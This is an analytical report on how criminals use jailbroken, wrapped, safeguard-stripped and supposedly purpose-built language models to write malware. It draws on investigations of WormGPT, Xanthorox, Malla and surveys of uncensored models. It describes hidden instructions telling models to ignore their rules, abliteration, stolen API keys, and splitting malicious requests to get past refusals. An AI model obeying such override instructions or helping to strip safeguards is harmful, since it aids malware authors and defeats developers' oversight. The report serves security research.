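# Malicious, safeguard-stripped and mainstream language models in malware writing

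## How jailbroken, safeguard-stripped and purpose-built malicious models differ

Malware, short for malicious software, is software written to damage computers, spy on their owners or take control of machines without permission. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand money for the key. An infostealer copies passwords and card details, and a remote-access trojan lets an attacker operate a computer remotely. Legitimate software does many of the same things, and differs mainly in that the owner has agreed to them. For example, backup software encrypts files, and company technicians routinely operate other people's computers remotely.

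Criminals have been trying to get large language models to write malware since soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Some misuse a model that a mainstream company offers to the public. Others download a model with its refusals removed, or pay for a service that its seller advertises as built for crime. Writers on the subject tend to call any of these "uncensored" or "malicious" AI, which obscures how differently they work and who is in a position to stop them.

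### Weights and safeguards

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model on suitable hardware. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), guided by more than 100 experts, describes several levels of access between total secrecy and total openness. At one of these levels, some makers let customers train a closed model further on the maker's own machines, so customers can change the model's behaviour without holding its weights.

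Open-weight models have legitimate uses. A hospital or law firm can run one without sending confidential data to anyone, and a researcher can study its internals. According to the safety report, the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks.

Makers of both kinds try to limit misuse with two layers of safeguards. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, distinguishes alignment, which trains a model to decline certain requests, from guardrails, which act in real time while somebody is using it. ChatGPT will normally decline to write a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into handing over a password, because training has built that habit into the model's weights. Its maker can also add filters around the model that check what goes in and what comes out, along with identity checks, account monitoring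 and bans. Neither layer is fully reliable, and the safety report found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate even though developers had made models harder to trick.

Downloaded weights include the model's trained refusals but almost none of the developer's other safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can do: monitor usage, limit its rate, spot odd activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy someone else has downloaded. The developer can still publish a filter alongside the weights, but the person running the model decides whether to switch it on, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such external safeguards as trivial to disable.

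Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use two OpenAI releases to illustrate that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete such files, which is a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers according to the safety report, but someone more determined will find another copy.

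Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is another safeguard that survives a download. Removing the model's refusals then uncovers nothing, because the model never learned the material. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has markedly reduced what some models know about biological weapons risks, though one attempt on gpt-oss had little effect. Filtering looks less promising for malware, because attacking and defending computers require much of the same knowledge. They consider it an open question whether a developer can filter out what attackers need while keeping what defenders need.

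### Four questions

Four questions distinguish these models better than labels such as "uncensored": whether someone changed the input, the weights or the filters outside the model; who made the change; whether it added skill at crime or only removed refusals; and who can still see and stop the model's use.

Jailbreaking is the smallest change because it alters only the model's input. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The weights stay the same, so the model's refusals remain intact for other users. Sellers can automate jailbreaking with what Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* calls a wrapper, a layer of software between the official model and its users. The wrapper adds hidden instructions to what a customer types into the seller's chat window, then sends the combined text to a mainstream company's model, which the seller offers under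 a different name.

Changing a model's weights alters the model itself, and the effect lasts. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, which can teach it new material as well as weaken its refusals. Abliteration edits the weights directly, without further training, so that the model stops refusing. People also merge altered models and compress them to run on cheaper machines. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) traced how these models derive from one another and found more than 11,000 uncensored models. Filters outside the model may not need tampering, since anyone running an open-weight model privately can leave them out, and a company can relax its own for a customer it trusts.

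Who changed a model affects who is responsible for it and whether the change can be undone. A maker that lowers a model's refusals for approved users can raise them again, but it cannot undo the same change once an outsider has made it to a downloaded copy and posted the result. Casper and colleagues add that many parties in several countries often modify an open-weight model in turn, which makes it hard to determine who is responsible for a harm.

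Advertising blurs the distinction between adding skill and removing refusals more than any other. A model that refuses to write ransomware may be able to write it. Removing the refusals exposes that ability but does not improve it, so a model that writes poor code will still write poor code. Adding skill requires training the model on relevant material, as the creator of WormGPT, a criminal chatbot from 2023, claimed to have done with malware data. A buyer cannot verify such a claim by watching the model produce a malicious script, because the original model might have produced the same script with its refusals removed. A fair test compares the altered model with the original after refusals have been removed from both.

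Sellers can also add practical abilities without changing the model. Talos found sellers advertising criminal services that connect a language model to other software for sending email or scanning websites for vulnerabilities. Such a service may be more useful to a criminal than the model alone, and it could use the developer's published weights unchanged.

The maker of a closed model can read the requests that reach its servers and close the account that sent them. When the requests come through a wrapper, the company sees the seller's account and may know nothing about the seller's customers, but one ban can cut them all off, at least until the seller opens another account. When a model runs on a private computer, nobody outside sees how it is used.

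A rented open-weight model falls somewhere between. The larger models need more computing power than most people own, so many users reach them through a hosting company, which could watch for misuse. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reported on a Palo Alto firm that openly sells access to stripped models and promised, when announcing a new one, to retain neither inputs nor outputs. Such a host can still stop a customer, but it has discarded most of the evidence that would give it a reason to. These differences in monitoring also skew the evidence about crime, because mainstream companies can count misuse on their own services, but a high count there doesn't show whether private use is common or rare.

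The answers give five types.

| Type | What changes | Who changes it | Skill at crime added? | Who can see the use and stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken closed model | The input only | The user | No | The maker |
| Wrapper | The input, through hidden instructions; sometimes also fine-tuning on the maker's own service | The seller | Usually not, though the seller may attach other tools | The seller, and the company running the underlying model |
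| Safeguard-stripped open-weight model | The weights; outside filters are absent or optional | Someone other than the maker | No, only refusals removed | Nobody on a private computer; otherwise the host |
| Purpose-built malicious model | The weights, through training or fine-tuning for crime | A developer with criminal aims | Yes, or at least that is the aim | The seller or host; nobody on a private computer |
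| Reduced-safeguard version | Refusals, outside filters or both | The maker | Not by this change | The maker, which also chooses the users |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is an example of a reduced-safeguard version. The other types can overlap. A wrapper can be built on a stripped open-weight model as easily as on a closed one. Fine-tuning on criminal material may remove a model's refusals without teaching it anything useful, in which case a developer who set out to make a purpose-built model ends up with a stripped one. A brand name doesn't reliably show which type a service is, either. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, traced two services that both called themselves WormGPT to models from different companies.

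### Unit 42's definition

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, defines malicious language models as models "built or adapted specifically for offensive purposes" whose ethical constraints and safety filters were deliberately removed, either during the original training or in later fine-tuning. Unit 42 adds that sellers market these models in underground forums and on Telegram, with features for writing phishing emails and malware and for scouting targets.

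A model's purpose is hard to determine from its weights, because it depends on the people who make, sell and use the model, and two people can have opposite plans for identical weights. Attacking computers can also be lawful. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report what they find, and a tester may want the same script as a criminal. Talos describes an uncensored model that is popular among cybercriminals and that its makers offer to corporate security teams for both offensive and defensive work. The Palo Alto firm also markets its stripped models to "defenders", and some of the demand is surely real, given how many users complain that mainstream models mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones. But Wright also cites a test by the news site TechCrunch in which the firm's AI agreed to write code for stealing saved browser passwords.

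Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, has had to judge models by intent, because its content policy prohibits those designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) pointed out that stripping a model's safeguards does not necessarily mean designing it for any of those purposes. In early October 2026, the platform took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The uploader had labelled the stripped version "for offensive cyber". A second stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader, without those words in its name, was still available in November to anyone who accepted its conditions.

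It is unclear whether Hugging Face removed the model because of its label, or whether an uploader can satisfy the policy by renaming a file. Stokel-Walker found other models still on the site whose uploaders openly advertised them for offensive work, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one and left the rest. A developer of software for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the process turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. This fairly describes what happens to the weights, but it does not settle whether giving everyone access to such models is wise. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, thought the platform's catalogue "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

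Unit 42 could not establish the other half of the definition, the removed constraints, for its own two examples, although this half seems easier to verify. The developers of WormGPT 4, a subscription service that borrowed the older brand, neither confirm nor deny that they trained or fine-tuned a model, and they may be relying on a persistent jailbreak. The creator of KawaiiGPT, a free tool, says it is a custom-built model, a claim that Unit 42 repeats with the words "whether true or not". Both tools wrote malicious code when the researchers asked for it, but this does not show whether anyone altered a model's weights. If nobody did, both tools are wrappers and fall outside the definition that Unit 42 uses them to illustrate.

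The definition also excludes malware written with a mainstream model whose safeguards are working. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. The model refused the plainly malicious requests. The operator then asked for components that each had some innocent use, such as a short program that bundles files and sends them to a messaging app, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI notes that such outputs are not inherently malicious, and a model trained to refuse them all would probably have refused honest programmers too.

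The outer layer of safeguards ended this operator's use of ChatGPT when OpenAI linked the accounts to one another and closed them. The company found no evidence that its models had given the group abilities it could not have got from public sources. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available. OpenAI has an interest in finding little uplift, and it could not follow the code outside its platform.

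Unit 42's definition therefore describes a market better than it describes a class of models. It covers what sellers promise and buyers hope for, and courts and hosting platforms have good reason to consider a model's purpose. However, it is an unreliable guide to danger, because it includes weak models with sensational advertising but not capable safeguard-stripped models uploaded for research.

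### A worked example

Suppose a seller on Telegram offers "custom criminal AI, trained from scratch, no limits" for $100 a month. The buyer gets a chat window that will answer anything, including requests for malware. This could be almost any of the five types, and an investigator would have to examine the system behind the chat window to tell which.

If an investigator recovers a service's hidden instructions and finds that they tell another company's model to ignore its rules, the service is probably a wrapper around that model. A model trained from scratch would have no rules to ignore. The seller of a wrapper changes only the model's input and adds no criminal skill, and the company behind the model can confirm the finding from its own records and close the account. A similar case is Xanthorox, a service whose creator claimed to run custom-built models on private servers. TrendAI's *The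 Devil Reviews Xanthorox* concluded that it was at least partly a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini, and Google confirmed that the service had been using its models.

If the investigator instead finds a rented server running a well-known open-weight model with its refusals removed, the service is a safeguard-stripped model, even though the advertisement and the chat answers are the same. The model's original maker can do nothing about it. The company renting out the server can shut it down, which will temporarily disrupt the seller's business. Customers who learn which model they have been paying for can download a similar one for free.

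A third possibility is that the server also holds a training set of malware code and criminal manuals, and records of fine-tuning on them. This is the first finding to support the word "custom", and it makes the model purpose-built in the sense that the developer intended it for malicious use. To find out whether the training worked, the investigator would have to compare the model with the safeguard-stripped model it was trained from. If the two write equally good malware, buyers are paying for an improvement they didn't get.

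The seller might instead have obtained an approved customer's login to a version of a mainstream model with reduced safeguards. In that case, the maker reduced the model's refusals for the approved customer, and the seller changed only who uses the account. This could be the most capable of the possible services and also the easiest to shut down, because the maker knows which customer the login belongs to.

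An investigator's classification of a service applies to the day of the test and may also soon be out of date. A seller who loses one account can connect the same chat interface to another company's model, or to a stripped one, over a weekend. TrendAI thought it possible that Xanthorox drew on several models at once.

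## What investigators found behind the "malicious AI" sold to criminals

WormGPT was the first criminal chatbot to become widely known. Its seller announced it in March 2023 on Hack Forums, an underground forum, and opened it to customers that June. Simonovich puts the price at €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, and a private installation at about €5,000. On 8 August 2023 the reporter Brian Krebs named the person behind the seller's alias. WormGPT closed the same day, and its makers blamed media attention.

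The service reportedly ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. According to Unit 42, WormGPT's creator claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on confidential data with an emphasis on malware, allegedly including malicious code, accounts of how to exploit software flaws, and phishing templates. That would make WormGPT a purpose-built malicious model, but the claim comes from its seller, and outsiders have not seen the data to check it. The fact that WormGPT wrote malware on request is also weak evidence of such training, because EleutherAI had not trained GPT-J to refuse requests.

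Some customers never received a model. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that they paid for WormGPT on a website that promised to email access automatically once the cryptocurrency arrived, but they received nothing. The same thing happened with FraudGPT, a rival that cost €90 a month and advertised a wider range of criminal uses. Forum users complained that both services had cheated them.

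WormGPT still made money. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments totaling $28,325 to two cryptocurrency addresses that the service used between 20 July and 12 September 2023. This sum measures sales, but it doesn't show how many buyers received anything or whether any of them used it to write malware.

### The Malla study

The failed purchases were part of a larger study of the market by Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington, who use "Malla" as an abbreviation for malicious applications of language models. They searched five dark-web marketplaces and four forums, including Hack Forums, BreachForums and XSS, using keywords related to language models, and collected 13,353 listings. Only 25 of the listings, posted by 11 sellers, offered malicious AI services, 14 in total.

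The researchers added 198 free chatbots to the 14 services, taking them from Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on an existing model. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of its three answers to a criminal request was usable. The resulting 212 samples date from February to September 2023, so the study provides little evidence of what a service could do today.

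Nearly all the free chatbots ran on closed models: 174 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, six on GPT-4 and 16 on models from Anthropic. Only two used an open-weight model. These counts are weak evidence of what criminals prefer, because users could choose only from the models that the two websites offered.

The paid services are more informative, though the researchers obtained only nine of the 14, buying seven and getting two as free samples. The seller of another, DarkBERT, became suspicious when they asked how well it performed and refused to sell. The nine therefore over-represent sellers who had a product to deliver.

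Two of the nine services relied on jailbreak prompts and cost a few forum tokens. The team identified the models behind four others from their source code, network traffic or hosting pages. For the remaining three, it trained a classifier on 15,114 answers from six candidate models and used it to check which model each service's answers most resembled. In tests, the classifier's precision and recall were both 0.87. It could only match a service to one of those six models, but its results agreed with what the services' pages and traffic suggested.

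| Service (2023) | Price | Underlying model | Answers containing code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model | 52% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 57% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 (inferred) | 65% |
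| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 (inferred) | 21% |

Lin and colleagues found no clear link between price and quality. The three services on GPT-3.5 differed enormously, probably because some sellers' hidden instructions suppressed the model's refusals better than others. Only 14% of answers from XXXGPT, one of the three, contained any code in the requested format. FreedomGPT's model was not very good at programming. It produced code 90% of the time, but most of that code would not compile, meaning that the computer could not turn it into a program.

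Six of these seven services depended on OpenAI. The study classes the Davinci models as "uncensored" because they answered criminal requests without a jailbreak, but OpenAI held the weights and could withdraw the models. When OpenAI retired both models on 4 January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working at the same time. FreedomGPT, which used a downloadable model, was still running in March.

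Code that compiles may still fail to do what a criminal wants. Two security professionals examined 30 compiled samples that VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, had not flagged. Four were harmless, and the rest had malicious functions, such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies. The team also asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in call-centre software installed on a test machine. Of the 50 programs it received, 22 compiled and none succeeded. Many of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. Seven programs did better against deliberately vulnerable training software, so the services could produce a textbook attack of the right general kind but could not adapt it to a real target.

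Lin and colleagues then looked for signs that anyone had used such code. VirusTotal had no earlier record of the samples they had generated. This is weak evidence that nobody had, because the search could only find identical files and a model rarely writes the same program twice.

### WormGPT becomes a brand

After WormGPT closed, anyone could use its famous name. Two sellers advertised new versions on BreachForums, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Customers used both through a chatbot on Telegram. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to both and tried to find out what they were.

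One chatbot, when pressed, identified its model as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Simonovich then extracted the hidden instructions, which told Grok to ignore its rules. A few days later, the seller had changed the instructions and added an order not to reveal them. The other chatbot's instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, and told the chatbot not to answer as the standard version would. That chatbot also gave technical details of its design that matched Mixtral's.

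A chatbot's statement about its own identity is poor evidence by itself. Models sometimes give the wrong name because they were trained on text that other models wrote, and a seller can instruct one to give a false name. Technical details are slightly better evidence, but Mixtral's are public, so a different model could have repeated them. Hidden instructions are stronger evidence because the seller writes them to control the model and does not expect customers to read them. Simonovich had both hidden instructions and technical details for the Mixtral service, so the identification looks sound.

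Simonovich also thought it likely that the seller of the Mixtral version had fine-tuned it on criminal data. The evidence for this is much weaker, because the hidden instructions would explain the model's behaviour in the tests without any extra training.

Simonovich told The Record (*Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI*) that xAI could in theory search its traffic for the instructions of the seller using its model and revoke that seller's access, though this "can be a cat-and-mouse game". Mistral AI could not do the same to the other seller, who used an open-weight model. Neither company answered the outlet's requests for comment.

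Cato also investigated Nytheon AI, which offered criminals six services under one name. Its operators built it from several legitimate models and gave it a long hidden instruction to ignore content policies, according to SC Media's *Dark web AI service abuses legitimate open-source models*. The product looked like an ordinary commercial chatbot.

### A working script and a working attack

WormGPT 4 went on sale in late September 2025 for $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access. Its makers would not identify the underlying model. KawaiiGPT, which appeared in July 2025, was free, and Unit 42 could set it up on most Linux computers in under five minutes. Downloading and configuring a large model usually takes longer, so KawaiiGPT's model may well have been running on someone else's servers.

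Unit 42 asked WormGPT 4 for a program that would lock one type of document on a Windows computer. It produced a working script with strong encryption and an option to send data to the attacker, and it wrote a menacing ransom note on request. KawaiiGPT wrote simpler scripts for moving between computers and stealing email. Unit 42 took the results as proof that "sophisticated" AI had become an everyday criminal product, but described the ransomware script as rudimentary.

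Both scripts covered the easier parts of a crime. Encrypting documents on a computer it already controls is easier for a ransomware gang than getting into the victim's network, running its program without security software stopping it, finding the files that matter, and preventing the victim from restoring them from backups. KawaiiGPT's script moved between computers by logging in as a legitimate user, so the attacker would need to have stolen that user's access already.

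A researcher's demonstration usually skips these obstacles because the researcher owns the test computer and knows what a correct answer looks like, which a beginner may not know. *Dark AI*, by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, describes more advanced forum products, most of them based on open-source tools for legitimate penetration testing. These products can automate much of an attack and generate a plan, but the plan does not always work. If the customer cannot interpret the output and take the next step by hand, the attack is likely to stall.

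Demonstrations can also make a service look worse than it is. An experienced criminal would correct the errors in a first draft and ask again, a process the Malla tests did not simulate. An attacker also doesn't need AI to do everything. A rough script may save a competent programmer an afternoon of work, and a well-written phishing email can do damage without any malware.

Subscriber and user counts are no better a guide to harm. WormGPT 4's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, and KawaiiGPT's creator reported more than 500 registered users, with several hundred active each week. These counts can include curious people, journalists and security researchers. Unit 42 concluded that attackers were "actively using" malicious models, but its tests of the two products did not include any attack on a real victim.

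### Xanthorox

Xanthorox seemed to be a more serious product. Its creator announced it in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums the following February, at $300 a month or $2,500 a year for an advanced package. The creator presented it as a step beyond the jailbroken services, with custom models that were trained on recent data, ran on private servers and had no connection to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The creator also ran a website and a YouTube channel, published detailed documentation, and maintained that Xanthorox was for ethical hacking and research.

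In TrendAI's tests, Xanthorox wrote clear, effective code for two tasks that a malware author might want done, with comments explaining how to use the code. Most of the other promised abilities were missing. The switch for internet access returned an error, and Xanthorox had no information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities and no separate store of criminal information. Its terms of service also banned phishing sites.

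TrendAI's researchers easily got Xanthorox to output its hidden instructions, which were to disregard moral limits and play a flirtatious female character. TrendAI wondered why a developer who controlled a custom model would need to jailbreak it. The chatbot's answers about its fine-tuning again described the removal of restrictions and the same personality, with no sign of extra technical training. Its answers repeatedly named its base model as Google's Gemini Pro, which runs only on the company's own computers.

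TrendAI also inferred the exact version, Gemini Pro 1.0, from the amount of text that Xanthorox could reportedly handle at once. The inference is shaky because the figure came from the chatbot itself, and a seller can set a lower limit than the model's own. Google had confirmed that Xanthorox was using its models, so the broader identification did not depend on this inference.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini, rather than a custom AI. Its creator had used freely available open-source software to connect them. Google disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

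Xanthorox's dependence on Google may also explain why it did so little. TrendAI suggests that browsing criminal websites or retrieving large amounts of data through Gemini would have made the service easier for Google to notice. A seller who secretly relies on a mainstream company's model has to keep customers from using it in obviously criminal ways, even if the product is advertised as having no restrictions.

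### Stolen and pooled access

A seller with many customers needs steady access to a commercial model. Programmers connect to such models with an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill, so the owner of a stolen key pays for whatever criminals do with it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers steal these keys by exploiting insecure open-source AI software and then resell them on a thriving black market.

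Stolen keys make monitoring harder. The AI company still sees every request, but the requests appear to come from a legitimate customer, perhaps one with a long and innocent history. Closing the account harms that customer, and the criminals can buy another key. Since the name on the account no longer identifies the user, the company may have to detect misuse from changes in the account's behaviour.

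Criminals have other ways of getting the same access. SecurityBrief UK's report on Google's May 2026 follow-up study describes relays that pass requests through intermediaries, automated account registration systems, and services that pool many accounts. In September, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Google was still seeing attackers steal access to paid AI services, as well as cloud computing that they could use to run their own models.

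A survey of criminal chatbots can easily miss the trade in stolen keys, because buyers get a mainstream model that hasn't been rebranded. They may have no use for a product like WormGPT. The model's refusals still apply unless the buyer can get round them.

### Services exposed since mid-2026

New brands have continued to appear. In August, Ticong (2026), in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*, reported on research by the security company Trellix into MessiahGPT, which promised help with an unusually broad range of crimes. Paubox's *Criminal AI services now sell phishing tools for $8* adds that paid plans started at $8 a month and that anyone could try 50 queries without registering. The low price is hard to reconcile with an expensive custom model, though the cheapest plan could be meant to attract customers.

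In September, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) described Luciferus, a subscription that its seller promoted as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The security company Sophos found that Luciferus could generate malware, though an ordinary model with its refusals removed might do the same.

A leak in the same year provided better evidence about another service. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and researchers at ITMO University studied its source code, which let them trace a customer's question to the model instead of questioning the chatbot. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) reported on 1 December that they found an open-weight Mistral model with hidden instructions to pretend to be an unrestricted AI.

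The seller had advertised automatic scanning of computers for ways in, and viruses that rewrite themselves to avoid detection, but neither feature existed. The model composed its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity, which customers could have read for free. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

Source code is about the strongest evidence an outsider can get, since it shows what a service does and what it only claims to do. But this code covers one service at one time, and its operator failed to keep it secret. A more competent seller might have both better security and a better product. However, the researchers also found other sellers on underground markets offering general-purpose models as specialised hacking AI for $60 to $700.

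### Why sellers exaggerate

The seller of a wrapper adds little to the underlying model. Customers could use that model directly, and many could find a jailbreak or download a stripped model themselves. Calling the product a custom AI gives them a reason to pay and hides the supplier, which might otherwise close the seller's account. TrendAI thought this second motive explained why Xanthorox's seller claimed to use private servers, since openly admitting that it used Gemini would have attracted Google's attention.

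Buyers of defective ransomware cannot complain to a consumer agency, and those with the least technical knowledge are least able to tell whether a script works. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos told Scientific American that scammers often target would-be scammers, particularly beginners who rely on tools other people wrote. The magazine reported that sellers learned from the early services that wrapping a model is cheap and that a slick name attracts buyers.

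Publicity also helps the sellers. WormGPT and FraudGPT received extensive news coverage, much of it about what such models might make possible. Experienced criminals were less impressed at the time, and Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* found that many users of underground forums were sceptical. Security companies also have a reason to take such advertisements seriously, because an alarming new threat helps them sell protection. The more useful investigations test the advertised claims, as TrendAI did with Xanthorox.

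### Do criminals build their own models?

Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in February 2026 that criminals "struggle to develop custom models and instead rely on mature models such as Gemini". Its evidence included discussions on English- and Russian-language forums as well as the Xanthorox investigation. (The same report covers state hackers who used Gemini directly, without any criminal service in between.)

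Google can see activity on Gemini unusually well, but a criminal group that had trained its own model would not appear in Google's records. A group with something valuable would also have good reason not to sell it to strangers for $50 a month. The services investigators can buy are, almost by definition, the ones that seek publicity. Google's conclusion is therefore convincing about the open market, but much less so about what capable groups keep for themselves.

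Other investigators of that market have reached similar results by different methods. Lin and colleagues found existing models behind all seven services they could trace. Cato and Positive Technologies, neither of which relies on Google's records, also found familiar models under new names. The original WormGPT is the best-known possible exception, though its seller also started from an existing model, GPT-J. None of these cases is good evidence that training on criminal material made a model better at writing malware.

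"Struggle" may overstate how hard criminals are trying to build their own models. Training a good model takes money, expertise and a lot of computing power, and TrendAI argued that models a criminal could run locally still could not match the major companies' services. That gap has since narrowed. The Positive Technologies study estimates that open-weight models take 5 to 13 months to match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. A seller who can download a capable model and remove its refusals has even less reason to build one.

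In 2025, Cato reported signs that some criminals were looking to recruit AI experts to develop custom models. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports more job offers for AI specialists since January 2026, but the advertisements it describes were for prompt engineers, who specialize in getting better results from existing models.

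## Surveys of downloadable models with refusals removed

Thousands of models without refusals are free to download from Hugging Face, so a criminal does not have to pay a seller on Telegram for one. Each listing usually includes a public description, a download count and the name of the account that posted the model. Researchers can count these models, trace their origins and test how they answer, but cannot see what people do with them after downloading them.

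Three studies since mid-2025 have counted downloadable models with refusals removed, and their totals range from about 8,600 to 12,400. All three totals include many copies of the same models. Only one study sorted the models by purpose, and it found few that uploaders meant for hacking.

### Tracing models through their relatives

By June 2024, Hugging Face hosted about 700,000 language models. Installing one takes at least ten minutes, so installing them all one after another on a single machine would take more than 13 years. Reading their descriptions is quicker, but many are incomplete. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, which shares some authors with the Malla study, therefore also used the relationships between models. A model's page often names the model it derives from and the data used to fine-tune it. A model made by fine-tuning a non-refusing model on toxic text probably doesn't refuse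 either, even if its description leaves that out.

The researchers first collected 17,104 models that might be uncensored, mostly by searching Hugging Face for 15 terms such as "uncensored", along with 1,309 datasets linked to them. They then built a small labelled set that included 1,218 models that a directory or an uploader had called uncensored and 1,218 whose makers described safety training. The set also had 171 datasets: 82 that their makers had moderated, 50 with harmful content, and 39 from which someone had deleted refusals and ethical objections.

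Next, the researchers joined the models and datasets in a graph, with an arrow from each one to anything derived from it by fine-tuning, merging, compression, abliteration or plain copying. Software turned the description of each model or dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers. A graph attention network, a type of neural network designed for linked data, then combined each item's numbers with those of its neighbours. It learned from the labelled examples how much weight to give each neighbour, then classified the rest. In total, it classed 11,598 of the 17,104 models as uncensored.

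To estimate the error rate, the researchers split the labelled set into five parts, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part. The network classified 98.9% of the labelled models correctly, compared with 74% for a simple search of the descriptions for suspicious words. Disclaimers caused some of its mistakes. For example, it classified an ordinary Llama model from Meta as uncensored because the model carried a warning about unpredictable output.

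The labelled models were probably easier to classify than the rest, because their descriptions or tags generally made clear what they were. The researchers therefore also put harmful questions to 84 of the models that the network had classed as uncensored, and concluded that all of them were uncensored. This is good evidence that the method mostly works, but a sample of 84 could easily contain no errors even if the error rate were 2% or 3%, which would mean a few hundred mistakes among 11,598 models.

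### What the total includes

About three-quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies of others. Compression, which stores the weights less precisely, has little effect on whether a model refuses. Excluding these copies leaves fewer than 3,000 models. Most of those were trained or fine-tuned on uncensored data, and smaller numbers were made by merging models or by abliteration.

"Uncensored" is also a broader category here than "safeguard-stripped", because it includes models that were never trained to refuse. Examples are GPT-J, which the original WormGPT reportedly used, and the first version of Mistral 7B, which had almost 20 million downloads. Seven ordinary releases from EleutherAI and Mistral AI account for about two-fifths of all downloads in the study. People use these models for all sorts of purposes, so their popularity is poor evidence of demand for models with their refusals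 removed.

In the uploaders' own descriptions, the researchers found 5,056 models offered for uncensored content in general and 3,446 for sexual role-play, but only 413 for offensive cybersecurity, less than 4% of the total. Another 807 were advertised for unrestricted coding. A general-purpose model may also write malware on request, so these figures don't measure how many models could help a criminal.

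A model described as "uncensored" may still have safeguards. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (July 2026) announced versions of two open-weight models that would answer questions on topics the originals avoided, to help researchers and journalists. The company kept the models' refusals of harmful requests, but a survey that searches for the word "uncensored" would probably count both models.

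### Who makes altered models, and from what

Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched Hugging Face for a different list of words and found 8,608 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) as of 9 September 2025. The list included "roleplay" and "unlock", which can also match models whose refusals have not been altered.

The repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts, most of which seemed to be run by individuals or small teams, not companies. The busiest account had posted 18.5% of the repositories. The top 20 together had posted 54% and received 86% of the recorded downloads.

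10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a later and larger survey, helps to explain this concentration. It found 12,360 repositories posted between January 2024 and early March 2026, and used GPT-5 to sort them. Of these, 3,471 were original uncensored models, 8,164 were compressed copies, and the rest were merged models and datasets. Removing refusals and repackaging the results are mostly the work of different people. At least 1,055 accounts produced an original, and 61% of them produced just one, whereas three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies.

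The people who repackage models may have no particular interest in removing refusals. One of the three accounts belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, a small fraction of them uncensored. Another takes requests from users. But their work makes uncensored models hard to get rid of, because copies remain in other accounts and on other sites after the original is deleted. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that a third of the models it surveyed had spread from Hugging Face to at least one of five other platforms.

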